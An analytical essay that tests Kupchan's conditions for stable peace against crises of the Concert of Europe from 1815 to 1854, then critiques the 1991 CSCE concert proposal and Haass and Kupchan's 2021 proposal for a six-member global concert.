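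The rulers also shared a fear of revolution. According to *Concerts and Dissonance*, a chapter on the diplomacy of the period, the French Revolution had terrified Europe's princes, and by 1815 the most conservative of them no longer clearly separated international order from order at home. *Ideas of Europe in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)* likewise describes a security culture that tied peace between states to legitimate monarchy within them. All five powers were monarchies in 1815, so they could agree at least on that principle.

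In Kupchan's account, social change then divided the members. Commerce and industry grew faster in some countries than in others, and governments responded differently to the rising middle and working classes. The revolutions of 1848 exposed these differences and effectively ended the Concert. Kupchan also cites its collapse as an example of how democratization can endanger peace.

If this is right, disputes among the powers should have increasingly set liberalizing governments against absolutist ones. We can check this against three episodes.

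### Troppau, 1820

In January 1820 a military revolt in Spain forced the king to accept a liberal constitution. Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted the allies to respond together. In a State Paper that May, the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, argued that the powers had formed their alliance to contain France and protect the territorial settlement, not to supervise the internal affairs of other states. He said Britain would act against a real danger to Europe, but not on an abstract principle. He added that British institutions and public opinion were too different from those of the allies for the governments to feel alike on every subject.

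Castlereagh had to defend his policy in Parliament, where a promise to suppress constitutions abroad would have been very hard to justify. Institutionalized restraint therefore limited what Britain could promise, although in Kupchan's theory it should make cooperation easier.

Another revolt broke out in Naples in July, and the rebels adopted the Spanish constitution. Austria, Prussia and Russia sent full delegations to a congress at Troppau that autumn, while Britain and France sent only observers. On 19 November, the three eastern powers issued a protocol. It declared that a state which changed its government by revolution, and so threatened others, would cease to belong to the alliance, and that the allies would bring it back by force if negotiation failed. Lindley recounts in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics* that the British representative returned from a trip to Vienna to find the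 document already signed. Britain and France refused to sign it.

The protocol is hard to reconcile with the agreement on non-interference that Kupchan describes, because its wording covered any member of the alliance, including a great power. In practice, the powers enforced it only against weaker states. Austria crushed the revolt in Naples in 1821, but when a revolution in Paris replaced the French king with Louis-Philippe in July 1830, the eastern monarchs recognized him. Non-interference held among the five great powers, perhaps because invading France would have meant a major war.

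The quarrel over Troppau was public but did little damage. Castlereagh objected to a general right of intervention much more than to Austria's action in Naples, which he thought Austria could justify by its own interests and treaties. Lindley finds that no serious issue was at stake between the powers, and Britain worked with the others again in later crises.

France, a constitutional monarchy, also crossed the supposed divide. Its army invaded Spain in April 1823, overthrew the constitution and restored the king's absolute power, with the support of the three eastern monarchies and over British objections. George Canning, who succeeded Castlereagh, wrote with some satisfaction that the alliance had split into three parts "as distinct as the constitutions of England, France, and Muscovy."

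### Belgium, 1830–1839

The Belgian revolution was a harder test, because territory was at stake as well as a principle. The Dutch king asked every great power except France for military help. Russia favored intervention and mobilized troops, but Poland rebelled against Russian rule in November 1830 and the tsar needed the troops there. So Russia held back in Belgium partly because it lacked the means to intervene.

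A conference of the five powers opened in London on 4 November 1830, and by late January 1831 it had issued protocols on Belgium's borders and independence. Ten years after Troppau, three absolutist governments had accepted the results of a revolution. Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert*, quotes the pledge in which the five powers renounced any increase of territory, "any exclusive influence" and any separate advantage. When the Belgians elected Louis-Philippe's son king in February, Louis-Philippe declined the offer.

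In August 1831 the Dutch attacked Belgium. France sent an army at Belgium's request and persuaded the Dutch to go home, but then broke a promise to withdraw its own troops. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, wrote that if the French stayed there would be "a general war, and war in a few days." Prussia threatened to move troops into its Rhine provinces. In Paris, the ambassador of liberal Britain led his colleagues from absolutist Austria, Prussia and Russia in pressing liberal France to withdraw, and the French left in September.

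A year later the powers divided by regime type. The Dutch still held Antwerp and were hindering shipping on the river Scheldt. The eastern powers would go no further than economic pressure, so Britain blockaded the river while a French army marched on Antwerp. Russia left the conference, and Austria and Prussia protested. The historian Paul Schroeder, whom Lindley quotes, thinks this caused the most serious war scare of the affair. But no great power fought another. The Dutch gave up Antwerp, the French withdrew, and the Dutch and Belgians signed a final treaty in April 1839.

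### From 1848 to the Crimean War

In February 1848 revolutionaries in Paris proclaimed a republic, and by the end of March revolts had spread to Vienna, Berlin and much of Italy. Lumen Learning, a course publisher, notes that the powers called no congress to restore the old system, and it cites a historian who thinks that system ended in 1822. Evans's *War and Revolution in 1848* dates the breakdown of the 1815 settlement to the revolutions and their immediate aftermath. This broadly supports Kupchan's date.

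But the new French republic did not behave like a revolutionary state. *European Restoration* lists it alongside Austria, Prussia and Russia among the governments that worked to defeat the uprisings, and in 1849 the republic sent an army to Rome to restore the pope. The five powers could also still reach agreements. In May 1852, after a war over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, they all signed a protocol in London on the Danish succession.

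In these years, the great powers came closest to war with each other in November 1850, when Austria and Prussia mobilized over the leadership of Germany. Both were German monarchies run largely by landed aristocrats, so a widening social gap does not explain their quarrel.

In the Crimean War, liberal Britain fought absolutist Russia alongside France, which was no longer a liberal country. Louis-Napoleon had overthrown the French republic in 1851 and ruled as Emperor Napoleon III. Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube in 1853. Austria, Britain, France and Prussia drafted a compromise, but it failed when the Ottoman government insisted on changes. Britain and France declared war on Russia in March 1854.

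Austria's conduct is even harder for Kupchan to explain. In 1849 a Russian army helped save the Austrian emperor from a revolution in Hungary. Yet Austria demanded that Russia leave the Danube provinces, and in December 1854 it signed an alliance with Britain and France, although it never joined the fighting. If differences between societies destroyed the Concert, Austria should have supported Russia. It sided with the western powers because Russian control of the lower Danube threatened its position.

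Kupchan's explanation accounts for the upheaval of 1848 better than for the war of 1854. The industrial gap between Britain and Russia had grown by then, but the two had already been rivals over the Ottoman Empire in the 1820s, and the great powers' regimes had become more alike in some respects. France was more authoritarian than it had been under Louis-Philippe, and Prussia had acquired a constitution.

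### Gunitsky's charge

In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, Seva Gunitsky argues that the Concert met neither of Kupchan's two necessary conditions. He quotes Kupchan's statements in chapter 5 that "there was not a high degree of cultural commonality among Concert members" and that the five had "diverse social orders." Kupchan also finds "considerable diversity as to regime type." Most members therefore lacked institutionalized restraint too, though Kupchan treats that condition only as helpful.

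Kupchan's second chapter, however, lists the Concert among the cases that benefited from "narratives of cultural and religious commonality." The two chapters do not strictly contradict each other, since leaders can build a narrative around a fairly slight likeness. In September 1815, for instance, an Orthodox tsar, a Catholic emperor and a Protestant king formed the Holy Alliance and promised to treat one another by Christian principles. But if a narrative that spans three rival churches is enough, the condition excludes very few pairs of countries. Shared Christianity was also a weak bond. Most governments that joined the Holy Alliance did not take it seriously, Britain stayed out, and in 1854 Britain and France went to war against Christian Russia on the side of the Muslim Ottoman Empire.

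Aristocrats governed all five countries, which fits Kupchan's condition of compatible social orders, but their economies were very different. Britain had factories and wage laborers, while Russian nobles owned serfs. Kupchan's own mechanism suggests why these differences did so little to prevent restraint. Incompatible social orders cause trouble when societies integrate, and the Concert hardly integrated its members. They had no customs union or joint parliament and left each other's social orders alone, so attending a conference with Britain did not threaten Russian nobles' ownership of serfs.

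Kupchan's brief reply, that the review covers only three of his twenty cases, is a fair defense of the theory as a whole. But it doesn't justify calling a condition necessary, because one clear success without that condition shows that it isn't. Kupchan also suggests that the disagreement is mainly about interpretation, but it isn't, because Gunitsky relies on Kupchan's own description of the Concert.

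Kupchan had already conceded that war among the five powers was never quite unthinkable, so he could have made a better defense by saying that the Concert fell short of stable peace and did not need to meet the conditions for it. But that would have left him without a successful group of great powers, since the Concert was his only one. Either way, the Concert cannot show that great powers need similar societies or cultures to refrain from exploiting each other.

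Another of Gunitsky's objections is weaker. He says Britain and Russia held back after 1815 out of geopolitical necessity, not a wish to accommodate a rival, since neither could risk provoking the rest of Europe. But in Kupchan's theory, necessity usually prompts the first concession. The motive fits the theory, even if the powers made no concession of the kind it describes.

### How a long war changes the payoffs

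Jervis offers an explanation for the Concert other than similar societies, and he starts from its timing. He counts only three concerts in modern history: one from 1815 to 1854, which was strongest before 1822, and two very short ones in 1919–20 and 1945–46. Each followed a great war against a state that had tried to dominate the others.

Normal balance-of-power politics assumes that states are willing to ally with almost anyone as their interests shift, and that they regard war as an acceptable tool. A long war against a would-be hegemon undermines both assumptions. The victors have become used to working together and distrust the loser too much to treat it as an ordinary partner. They also know what another war would be like, which makes them less willing to fight one.

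Jervis uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to describe the change. In this game, each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, but both do better when they cooperate than when they compete. The invented numbers below show what one power gets from a single crisis.

| Outcome | Before the great war | After it |
|---|---|---|
| It exploits the other's restraint | 10 | 7 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
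| Both compete | 4 | 1 |
| The other exploits its restraint | 0 | 0 |

In a single crisis, a government gains by exploiting the other side, both before and after the war. But governments expect to meet again, so suppose each power holds back until the other exploits it, and competes in every crisis after that. Before the war, a government that exploits the other side gains 4 points once (10 − 6) and loses 2 points in each later crisis (6 − 4). Restraint is worthwhile only if it expects at least two later crises, which means a two-in-three chance, after each crisis, that another will follow. After the war, it gains only 1 point and loses 5 in each later crisis, so a one-in-six chance of another crisis is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

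Jervis explains each of these changes. A power gains less by exploiting another because the other members will oppose it. Open competition does more harm because it could set off revolutions or let the defeated state recover. A power that gets exploited can expect some help from the rest of the group, so it ends up little worse off than if it had competed from the start.

None of these payoffs requires the powers to have similar governments. Jervis would therefore expect different kinds of regimes to sustain a concert as long as the effects of the war last. Regime type matters mainly through the fear of revolution, which made conflict riskier for every government, though less so for Britain and France. In 1854 the king of Prussia still wrote that he would defend Austria against revolution "from self-preservation," even though he found Austria a scheming and inconvenient neighbor.

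Jervis thinks a concert needs more than two major powers, because a state that has been exploited must be able to turn to others for help. He suspects that this is partly why cooperation collapsed so quickly after 1945, when only the United States and the Soviet Union mattered.

He expects concerts to decay as memories of the war fade and each state comes to believe that it has sacrificed more than the others. That fits the Concert's gradual weakening, but fading memories do not fully explain the Crimean War. Lord Aberdeen, the British prime minister in 1854, had seen the aftermath of the battle of Leipzig in 1813, and the Russian foreign minister, Karl Nesselrode, had been at the Congress of Vienna. The two short concerts are also a problem, because they followed world wars that were even more destructive than the Napoleonic ones. So even if a great war is necessary for a concert, it is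 not sufficient. Jervis attributes the failure after 1918 largely to the American and Russian withdrawal, and the failure after 1945 partly to the division of Germany and to nuclear weapons.

### Territory and meetings

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev gives more weight to the peace settlement than to the war. His 2005 article *Territory and Commitment* argues that the Vienna settlement enforced itself. The victors distributed territory so that enough powers had a stake in defending the new map that any challenger could expect to fail. Prussia, for example, received land on the Rhine, which gave it a reason to resist France. Promises to uphold the settlement were credible because keeping them was in each power's interest.

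On this view, regime type hardly matters, because a tsar and a parliament can both calculate what they would lose. The arrangement should fail when the stakes change, regardless of what happens to the societies. Belgium is a partial counterexample, because the powers changed the map there without ending the peace. But they replaced the old barrier against France with a neutral state that served much of the same purpose.

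Lindley thinks the Concert's meetings increased transparency, meaning what states know about each other's intentions and capabilities, by gathering the powers in one place. Before the Concert, governments mostly dealt with each other in pairs, and five states need ten separate meetings for each to see every other once. He compares this with the partition of Poland in 1772, which Austria, Prussia and Russia took almost three years to arrange through bilateral diplomacy.

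His strongest example is the dispute over Poland and Saxony at the Congress of Vienna. Russia had 200,000 troops in Poland, meant to keep the territory, and offered Saxony to Prussia as compensation. On 30 December 1814 the Prussian minister said that refusing Prussia's claim to Saxony would amount to a declaration of war. Four days later Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance, each promising 150,000 troops if one of them was attacked. Castlereagh met Alexander the next day and made it fairly clear to him that the alliance existed. Russia then stopped supporting Prussia's full claim, and Prussia settled for two-fifths of Saxony and some land on the Rhine.

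Lindley rates the evidence that the Concert increased transparency as strong in that crisis, moderate to weak over Belgium, and weak over Naples and Spain. Much of the bargaining over Belgium took place in Paris, not at the London conference. He finds little sign that meetings calmed unjustified fears. The meetings mainly let governments make threats quickly and clearly, so that the other side backed down before a war started.

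This mechanism should work for powers with different kinds of regime, because a threat can be clear whatever kind of regime makes it. Meetings can also make disagreements more obvious, as Troppau did. But Lindley's comparison relies on a single earlier case, and he accepts that bilateral diplomacy was enough to settle it.

### Did norms restrain anyone?

Benjamin Miller, another political scientist, thinks that leaders with similar or moderate outlooks come to accept shared norms, such as consulting each other before they act, and that these norms produce the cooperation in a concert. By this reasoning, different kinds of regimes could form a concert if none tried to convert or overthrow the others.

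Korina Kagan denies that the Concert restrained its members at all. In *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997/98), she examines the crises between 1821 and 1841 over the decline of the Ottoman Empire. She finds a great deal of ordinary power politics, according to Lindley, and concludes that scholars who believe institutions restrain states lose their best example from international security. If she is right, we can't use the Concert to learn whether unlike regimes can restrain themselves, because there was no restraint.

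The Greek revolt of 1821 is the best case for comparing their claims. Russia saw itself as the protector of Orthodox Christians and had long competed with the Ottomans around the Black Sea. Russia broke off relations with the Ottomans that summer, and war seemed close. The Austrian foreign minister, Prince Metternich, and Castlereagh reminded Alexander of his promises not to act alone. Metternich also sent him exaggerated police reports that portrayed the Greeks as part of a wider revolutionary movement. By the middle of 1822, Alexander had given up the idea of war.

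Schroeder sees this as a ruler giving up real gains for a moral principle, while Henry Kissinger, in his history of the period, presents Alexander as Metternich's dupe. Lindley's view falls between the two. He calls the episode one of the clearest cases in which the Concert's norms changed an outcome, even though those norms were part of a campaign of deception. Metternich's appeals could work only on someone who cared about the alliance, so Kagan's denial seems too sweeping.

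Alexander had no parliament or constitution to hold him back, yet he showed more restraint in 1822 than any other leader in these crises. He died in 1825, and Russia's restraint ended in 1828, when his brother Nicholas went to war with the Ottomans.

### Ideological distance

Mark Haas is the most pessimistic about relations between different kinds of regimes. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), he argues that the greater the ideological distance between leaders (the gap between their beliefs about how to govern), the more threatened they feel by each other. When the gap is wide, they fear that a rival's ideas will spread to their own people, expect eventual conflict, and misread each other's signals.

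In his account, all five governments feared revolution more than they feared each other before 1830. The French revolution of 1830 and Britain's Reform Act of 1832 widened the political gap between Britain and France on one side and Austria, Prussia and Russia on the other. The latter three agreed in 1833 to support one another against revolution, and in 1834 Britain and France formed an alliance with the liberal governments of Spain and Portugal.

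The two groups did form, but they did not remain opposing sides. Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, had taken Syria from the Ottoman Empire with French sympathy. In July 1840 Britain joined the three absolutist powers in an agreement to force him out. France talked of war until October, when Louis-Philippe parted with his prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, rather than fight. In 1841 all five powers signed a convention on the Turkish straits.

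| Crisis | How the powers lined up | By regime type? |
|---|---|---|
| Poland and Saxony, 1814–15 | Austria, Britain and France against Prussia and Russia | No |
| Naples, 1820–21 | Austria, Prussia and Russia for a right to intervene; Britain and France declined | Yes |
| Greece, 1821–22 | Austria and Britain held back Russia | No |
| Spain, 1822–23 | France and the three eastern powers for intervention; Britain against | Partly |
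| Belgium, 1831 | The other four pressed France to withdraw | No |
| Belgium, 1832 | Britain and France used force; the eastern powers objected | Yes |
| Egypt, 1840 | Britain and the three eastern powers against France | No |
| Crimean War, 1854 | Britain and France, later allied with Austria, against Russia | No |

The powers divided clearly by regime type in only two of these eight crises, over Naples and over Belgium in 1832. Both began with a revolution, so the governments were partly arguing about which rulers had a right to their thrones. When the powers competed mainly over territory or influence, they were as likely to side with a different kind of regime as with a similar one. Eight crises are too few to establish a rule, but differences in regime type seem to obstruct agreement mostly when the dispute is about how a country should be governed.

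## Two proposals for a new concert: Europe in 1991, the world in 2021

If great powers with very different governments could hold back from exploiting one another after 1815, their successors might be able to set up a similar arrangement on purpose. Charles Kupchan's 1991 and 2021 proposals both aim to do this. His 2010 book sets stricter conditions for stable peace than either proposal does.

### A concert within the CSCE

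Charles and Clifford Kupchan's article appeared in the summer of 1991, as the Soviet Union's military alliance was dissolving. Humphreys lists plans by Mueller, Rosecrance and Zelikow, published between 1989 and 1992, that also took the old Concert as a model for European security.

The Kupchans treat a concert as the loosest form of collective security, whereas most writers contrast the two. They rank the forms by how many states belong and how firmly those states commit themselves. The most demanding is "ideal collective security," in which every state belongs and must respond automatically to aggression anywhere. The League of Nations fell short of that because its members could decide for themselves whether to fight. In a concert, a few great powers make no binding pledges and work out their response to each crisis in informal talks. In every form, members expect to combine against an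 aggressor instead of each looking after itself.

The brothers preferred a hybrid called concert-based collective security. They thought the ideal form of collective security promised too much, since few governments will fight over a distant quarrel just because they signed a pledge. A pure concert can act quickly and reflects who has power, but smaller states have no voice in it. In the hybrid, a small group of great powers would guide an organization to which every state in the region belonged.

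They claimed two main advantages over an ordinary balance of power. Regular consultation would give states less reason to arm out of mutual fear, and an aggressor would face a much stronger coalition. Suppose, for example, that five powers have strengths of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15, and the strongest attacks one of the weakest. If only a neighbor with a strength of 20 helps the victim, the defenders have 35 against 30, and an ambitious government might accept those odds. If all four resist, they have 70 against 30.

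The Kupchans set three preconditions for such an arrangement:

- *Distribution of power.* No state can be so strong that the others together could not overpower it.
- *Compatible views of order.* The major powers must broadly agree on what a stable and acceptable international order looks like.
- *Political community.* Their leaders need at least a minimum of solidarity, including a belief that preserving the international community serves their own long-term interests.

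They thought Europe met all three in 1991. The Soviet Union was withdrawing from Eastern Europe and could no longer hope to dominate the continent. Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted German unification, and no major power seemed to want to change borders by force. In November 1990 the leaders of 34 states had signed the Charter of Paris, which committed them to democracy, human rights and the peaceful settlement of disputes.

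The power condition was less clearly met than it seemed. It requires every member to be open to punishment by the rest, but the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than ten thousand nuclear warheads. The other members could have isolated either country or cut off its trade, but could hardly have threatened to defeat it.

The Kupchans chose the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) as the larger organization. It had brought together the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European state since the 1970s. It worked by consensus, so a single member could block a decision. The brothers proposed a security group within it of Britain, France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. NATO would continue for the time being in case the new arrangement failed.

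### Betts, Joffe and Mearsheimer

The political scientist Richard Betts replied in "Systems for Peace or Causes of War?" (1992) that enthusiasts for collective security were confusing the results of peace with its causes. Europe looked ready for such a system because no major power wanted to attack another. If one of them later decided to attack, the system would probably fail when its members most needed it. If the members did honor their pledges, they could turn a small war into a large one. Betts also objected to calling a concert a form of collective security, because a concert lets great powers manage smaller states, while collective security promises every state the same protection.

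Josef Joffe, a German editor and scholar, published his criticism the same year under the subtitle "Failed Dreams and Dead Ends." He argued that governments respond to aggression according to who the aggressor and victim are, and that they will not readily fight a friend on behalf of a stranger. In the example above, if a power with a strength of 20 stays out because it is friendly with the aggressor, the coalition falls from 70 to 50. If that power joins the aggressor, each side has 50.

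Lagon thought the end of the Cold War had produced the same illusion as the end of earlier great wars, when the victors mistook temporary agreement for lasting agreement.

The best-known attack came from John Mearsheimer, a realist political scientist who expects states to compete for power because no government above them can protect them. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argued that collective security requires states to trust one another but does not explain how they would come to do so. He added that members may disagree about who started a war, leave the fighting to others or respond too slowly, and that democracies will not want to give up the decision to go to war. He objected less to concerts, which he considered compatible with balance-of-power politics because their members cooperate only while it suits them, but for the same reason he denied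 that they were a form of collective security.

*Concerts and Collective Security* (Rendall, 2002) summarizes another of the critics' warnings, that states relying on a collective system might become complacent and not balance against an aggressor in time. Suppose the victim in the example and its neighbor had each cut their forces by a third because they expected everyone's help. If that help did not come, they would have about 23 against 30, instead of the 35 they could have had by relying on themselves.

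The Kupchans answered Mearsheimer in "The Promise of Collective Security" (*International Security*, summer 1995). They said he had mostly attacked the ideal form of collective security, which they had not recommended. They argued that a concert needs neither automatic pledges nor deep trust. If the wider coalition failed to form, states with vital interests at stake would still resist aggression, much as they would without any organization. They also complained that Mearsheimer left out domestic politics and leaders' beliefs, which they thought affect how threatening states find one another.

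This reply deals with most of Mearsheimer's practical obstacles, since the members of a concert make no general promise that they could break. But it reduces the benefit the Kupchans had claimed, because a threatened state can base its plans on a coalition of 70 only if the others have committed themselves, and the members of a concert have not. It also does not answer Betts's main point, because the Kupchans' own preconditions require the major powers to agree on the international order before the system can work.

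### From the Contact Group to the war in Ukraine

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, a few months after the Kupchans proposed it as one of the five powers in their concert. Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal and a collapsing economy. According to Aspenia Online, the conditions for a concert were arguably in place when the Cold War ended, but both American parties embraced unipolarity, an order with one dominant power. The Kupchans had required that no state be too strong for the others to restrain, and the United States was now closer to being that strong than any other state.

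Russian governments also made several proposals. In 1994 Russia suggested giving the CSCE a small executive committee and a coordinating role over other European organizations, including NATO. Western governments were not interested, and small states did not want a committee of large ones above them. The CSCE became a permanent organization, the OSCE, in 1995, but without a leading group of great powers. Akobia's doctoral thesis covers Russian plans for pan-European security from Boris Yeltsin to Dmitry Medvedev, who proposed a new security treaty in 2008. Akobia cites the Kupchans' article as an example of post-Cold War optimism.

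The nearest equivalent to the Kupchans' security group was the Contact Group, which Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the United States set up outside the CSCE in April 1994 to end the two-year-old war in Bosnia. These were the five powers on the Kupchans' list, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union. The Bosnian Serbs rejected the group's peace plan that summer. The war ended in late 1995, after NATO air strikes, a Croat and Bosniak offensive and negotiations that American diplomats dominated. The five powers could therefore work together without being friends, but their diplomacy did not stop the war without military force.

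As NATO prepared to expand, Charles Kupchan warned in the *New York Times* in November 1994 that expansion would split Europe. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including the former Soviet republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In April 2008 its leaders declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members. Russia fought a war with Georgia that August. In 2010 Kupchan still urged NATO to invite Russia to join. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

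In 2021 Haass and Kupchan suggested that regular, open consultation between Moscow and Washington might have reduced the friction over NATO's expansion. In a shorter article for Project Syndicate, they went further and suggested that a concert formed after the Cold War might have prevented Russia from seizing land in Georgia and Ukraine.

The old Concert offers some support for this view. Mueller, in *The Concert of Europe*, credits the victors of 1815 with quickly seeing the danger of leaving France dissatisfied and isolated. They made France a full member within three years. Russia got a much weaker role after the Cold War. A NATO–Russia Council existed from 2002. Vladimir Putin attended its meeting in Bucharest in April 2008, but only after NATO's members had issued their statement on Ukraine and Georgia, so he could only complain about a decision he had taken no part in making.

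However, the council did provide regular consultation, and Russia and Georgia still went to war four months later. Informal great-power assurances had a poor record too. In December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. That promise resembled what a concert would have offered Ukraine, and Russia broke it twenty years later.

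Poland and the Baltic states also had their own reasons to want NATO membership. A concert would have given a say in their security to Moscow, which had ruled or controlled them for decades. The arrangement might have made Russia less resentful but left its neighbors more exposed.

The war in Ukraine does not settle the debate about the 1991 plan, because nobody tried the plan. Russia may have become hostile because it was excluded, or it may have wanted control over its neighbors all along, in which case a concert would have lacked one of its preconditions. The invasion fits both explanations.

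### Six members and no votes

By 2021 Kupchan no longer expected the major powers to become more alike. He and Haass argued that the world would be multipolar and ideologically diverse, and that any new order would have to accommodate this.

Haass and Kupchan propose a global concert with six members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Together these members account for roughly 70% of world output and a similar share of military spending. Haass and Kupchan select members by power and influence, so democracies and nondemocracies would have equal standing. Russia's economy is not among the world's ten largest, but it qualifies because of its nuclear weapons and its influence abroad. They choose the EU over Germany or France because Europe's weight comes from its combined strength.

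The six would send senior diplomats to a permanent headquarters in a neutral place such as Geneva or Singapore. A small secretariat would support them, the chair would rotate every year, and leaders would hold regular and emergency summits. The African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN and the Organization of American States would keep delegations there but join meetings only on matters concerning their regions. The concert would have no votes, vetoes or binding agreements. It would prepare decisions in private and leave other bodies, such as the UN, to carry them out. The proposal lists artificial intelligence among the technologies for which the members might work out rules.

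A member that disliked an initiative would normally stay out rather than block it. Haass and Kupchan take this practice from the nineteenth century, when Britain stayed out of the interventions in Naples and Spain. They also cite France's abstention over Egypt in 1840, a weaker example because France talked of war for months before it backed down. Members could still act alone where they thought their vital interests were at stake, but only after exploring alternatives. The others would then coordinate a response.

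The members would accept that they disagree about domestic politics. Washington could go on criticizing Chinese repression, and Beijing could criticize American democracy. The members would also have to agree on what counts as unacceptable interference in each other's affairs, which the powers of 1820 failed to do.

The concert would defend existing borders and oppose the use of force to change them or to topple governments, unless there was an international consensus for it. This is harder than in 1815, when the powers had just negotiated a new map and promised to uphold it. The six members of the new concert still disagree about borders: China and India dispute a long stretch of theirs, China and Japan claim the same islands, and another island dispute has kept Russia and Japan from signing a peace treaty for the Second World War. Respect for existing borders does not resolve the question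 of Taiwan either, because Beijing regards the island as part of China. Haass and Kupchan hope that direct talks would at least prevent an accidental war there.

They also assume that no member is bent on conquest. They discuss Russia's land grabs in Georgia and Ukraine and China's military construction on disputed islands in the South China Sea, but conclude that neither country had become "implacably aggressive." If one did, the others would expel it and unite against it.

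Russia invaded Ukraine eleven months later. The United States, the EU and Japan imposed heavy sanctions. China and India abstained in March 2022 when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion, and both went on buying Russian oil. It is therefore hard to imagine the other five members uniting against Russia. The concert would also have had no clear way to expel Russia, since it would take no votes and China would presumably have objected. In April 2023, Haass and Kupchan still called in *Foreign Affairs* for talks with Russia on arms control and European security once there was a ceasefire.

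Haass and Kupchan also rejected a partnership in which the United States and China would run the world together. They thought it unsafe to make global stability depend on cooperation between two countries that would have enough trouble managing their relations in Asia. Such a partnership would also tend to divide the world into spheres of influence. Jervis gives another reason for wanting more than two members, which is that a power that has been exploited needs others to turn to.

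### The criticism and the reply

Stewart Patrick, who worked under Haass and alongside Kupchan at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the proposal "seductive but ultimately unpersuasive" in his World Politics Review column, *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*. The column appeared soon after the article. *Foreign Affairs* later printed two more criticisms with a reply from Haass and Kupchan, and Al Majalla republished the exchange.

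In that exchange, Nicu Popescu of the European Council on Foreign Relations argues that the original Concert is a poor model. He counts only 38 years without a war among its members, while the Cold War lasted 43 years without direct war between the superpowers, and few people want to repeat it. He also doubts a concert could have handled recent crises. China would probably not have joined sanctions against Russia over Crimea in 2014. When Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian aircraft in 2015, the United States and the EU would hardly have sided with Russia for the sake of great-power solidarity. Popescu thinks either the concert or the Western alliances would soon have collapsed.

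Haass and Kupchan accept the figure of 38 years and say they would gladly take a new concert that prevented major war until 2060. They deny that the United States would have to choose between the concert and its allies. NATO and the other alliances would remain, and the United States and its democratic partners would make up four of the six members. This should reassure US allies, but it gives China and Russia reason to suspect that the other four would agree on a position beforehand.

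Popescu also thinks that nuclear weapons would weaken a modern concert. In his view, diplomacy worked in the nineteenth century because some members might really have gone to war against another, a threat nuclear powers cannot credibly make. Nuclear weapons could instead strengthen a concert, since in Jervis's account restraint becomes more attractive as open conflict becomes more damaging. But Jervis also partly blames nuclear weapons for the failure of cooperation after 1945.

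Alan Alexandroff and Colin Bradford, the other critics in the exchange, agree that the major powers need an informal forum but would use the G-20. They say that in a six-member concert India and Japan would have to mediate among China, Russia, the United States and Europe, whereas the G-20's members could form different coalitions on different issues. Haass and Kupchan answer that a larger group is harder to manage and that the G-20 has mostly avoided security questions. They point to small groups that governments had already formed for particular problems, including the six-party talks on North Korea and the group that negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

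These examples are better evidence for small groups than for a permanent concert. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, while the six-party talks were under way, and the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018. The Iran talks show that China, Russia and the United States could negotiate limits on a dangerous technology while they were rivals in other areas. But the three were limiting another country's program, which demanded much less of them than limiting their own.

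### The proposals and the conditions of 2010

| | 1991 proposal | 2010 book | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Joint action against aggression in Europe | Friendship in which war becomes unthinkable | Fewer and less dangerous clashes among rivals |
| Domestic government | Spread of democracy expected to help | Checks on rulers helpful, not necessary | No test for members |
| Social order | No condition | Compatibility necessary | No condition |
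| Culture or community | A minimum of political community | Cultural commonality necessary | No cultural condition |
| Aims abroad | Compatible views of international order | Mutual strategic restraint | No member bent on conquest |

Kupchan's book does not require checks on rulers, so admitting members regardless of regime does not contradict it. The 2021 proposal does conflict with the book on social order and culture. The six members differ widely in how they organize their economies and distribute political power, and they have little religion or ancestry in common. If Haass and Kupchan were promising stable peace among them, the book would predict failure.

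They promise much less than that. Their concert would "mute and manage" differences they consider inescapable, and its members would tell each other which actions they would not tolerate. States that still need to issue such warnings see each other as possible threats, so they have not reached even the shallowest form of stable peace, and the book's conditions do not apply to them.

In the book, Kupchan attributes the Concert of Europe's success partly to its members' shared aristocratic rule, but the 2021 article uses the Concert as evidence that powers can cooperate whatever their domestic politics. If the book is right about why the Concert worked, Haass and Kupchan are expecting a similar result without one of its causes. Their proposal fits better with Jervis's explanation, which does not depend on similar societies.

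Jervis's account creates a different difficulty for Haass and Kupchan, because all three concerts he counts followed a great war. They acknowledge that the Napoleonic Wars produced the original Concert, but say only that the absence of such a war today is no excuse for complacency. The 1991 proposal had the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Cold War had ended with a clear loser, but without the years of joint fighting that taught the victors of 1815 to work together.

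The 1991 proposal called for members to act together against an aggressor and to feel some solidarity. It appeared when Moscow was adopting Western political ideas. By 2021 Kupchan had lowered both the aim and the requirements. He kept a version of the condition about members' aims abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that this may be the hardest to meet.

### Kupchan's recent writing and the "Core 5"

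In *The World in the Interregnum*, Kupchan (2026) still objects to seeing the world only as a contest between democracy and autocracy, because this made it taboo to talk to adversaries. He gives President Donald Trump some credit for reopening channels with China, but thinks Trump is dismantling the old order without any design for a new one. Kupchan also writes that Russia and China are openly trying to overturn the liberal order, which they regard as a cover for Western dominance. Their rejection of that order violates the 1991 requirement of compatible views, unless the powers first agree on a different kind of order. It is not necessarily inconsistent with the 2021 proposal's assumption, because a government can reject the liberal order without planning to conquer its neighbors.

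He recommends such an order in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Between Two Orders*, which asks all countries to tolerate differences over values and government so that they can cooperate on common problems. Yet he ends by hoping that democracies will recover and "ultimately" prevail over autocratic alternatives, so Chinese leaders could reasonably ask how long he means the tolerance to last.

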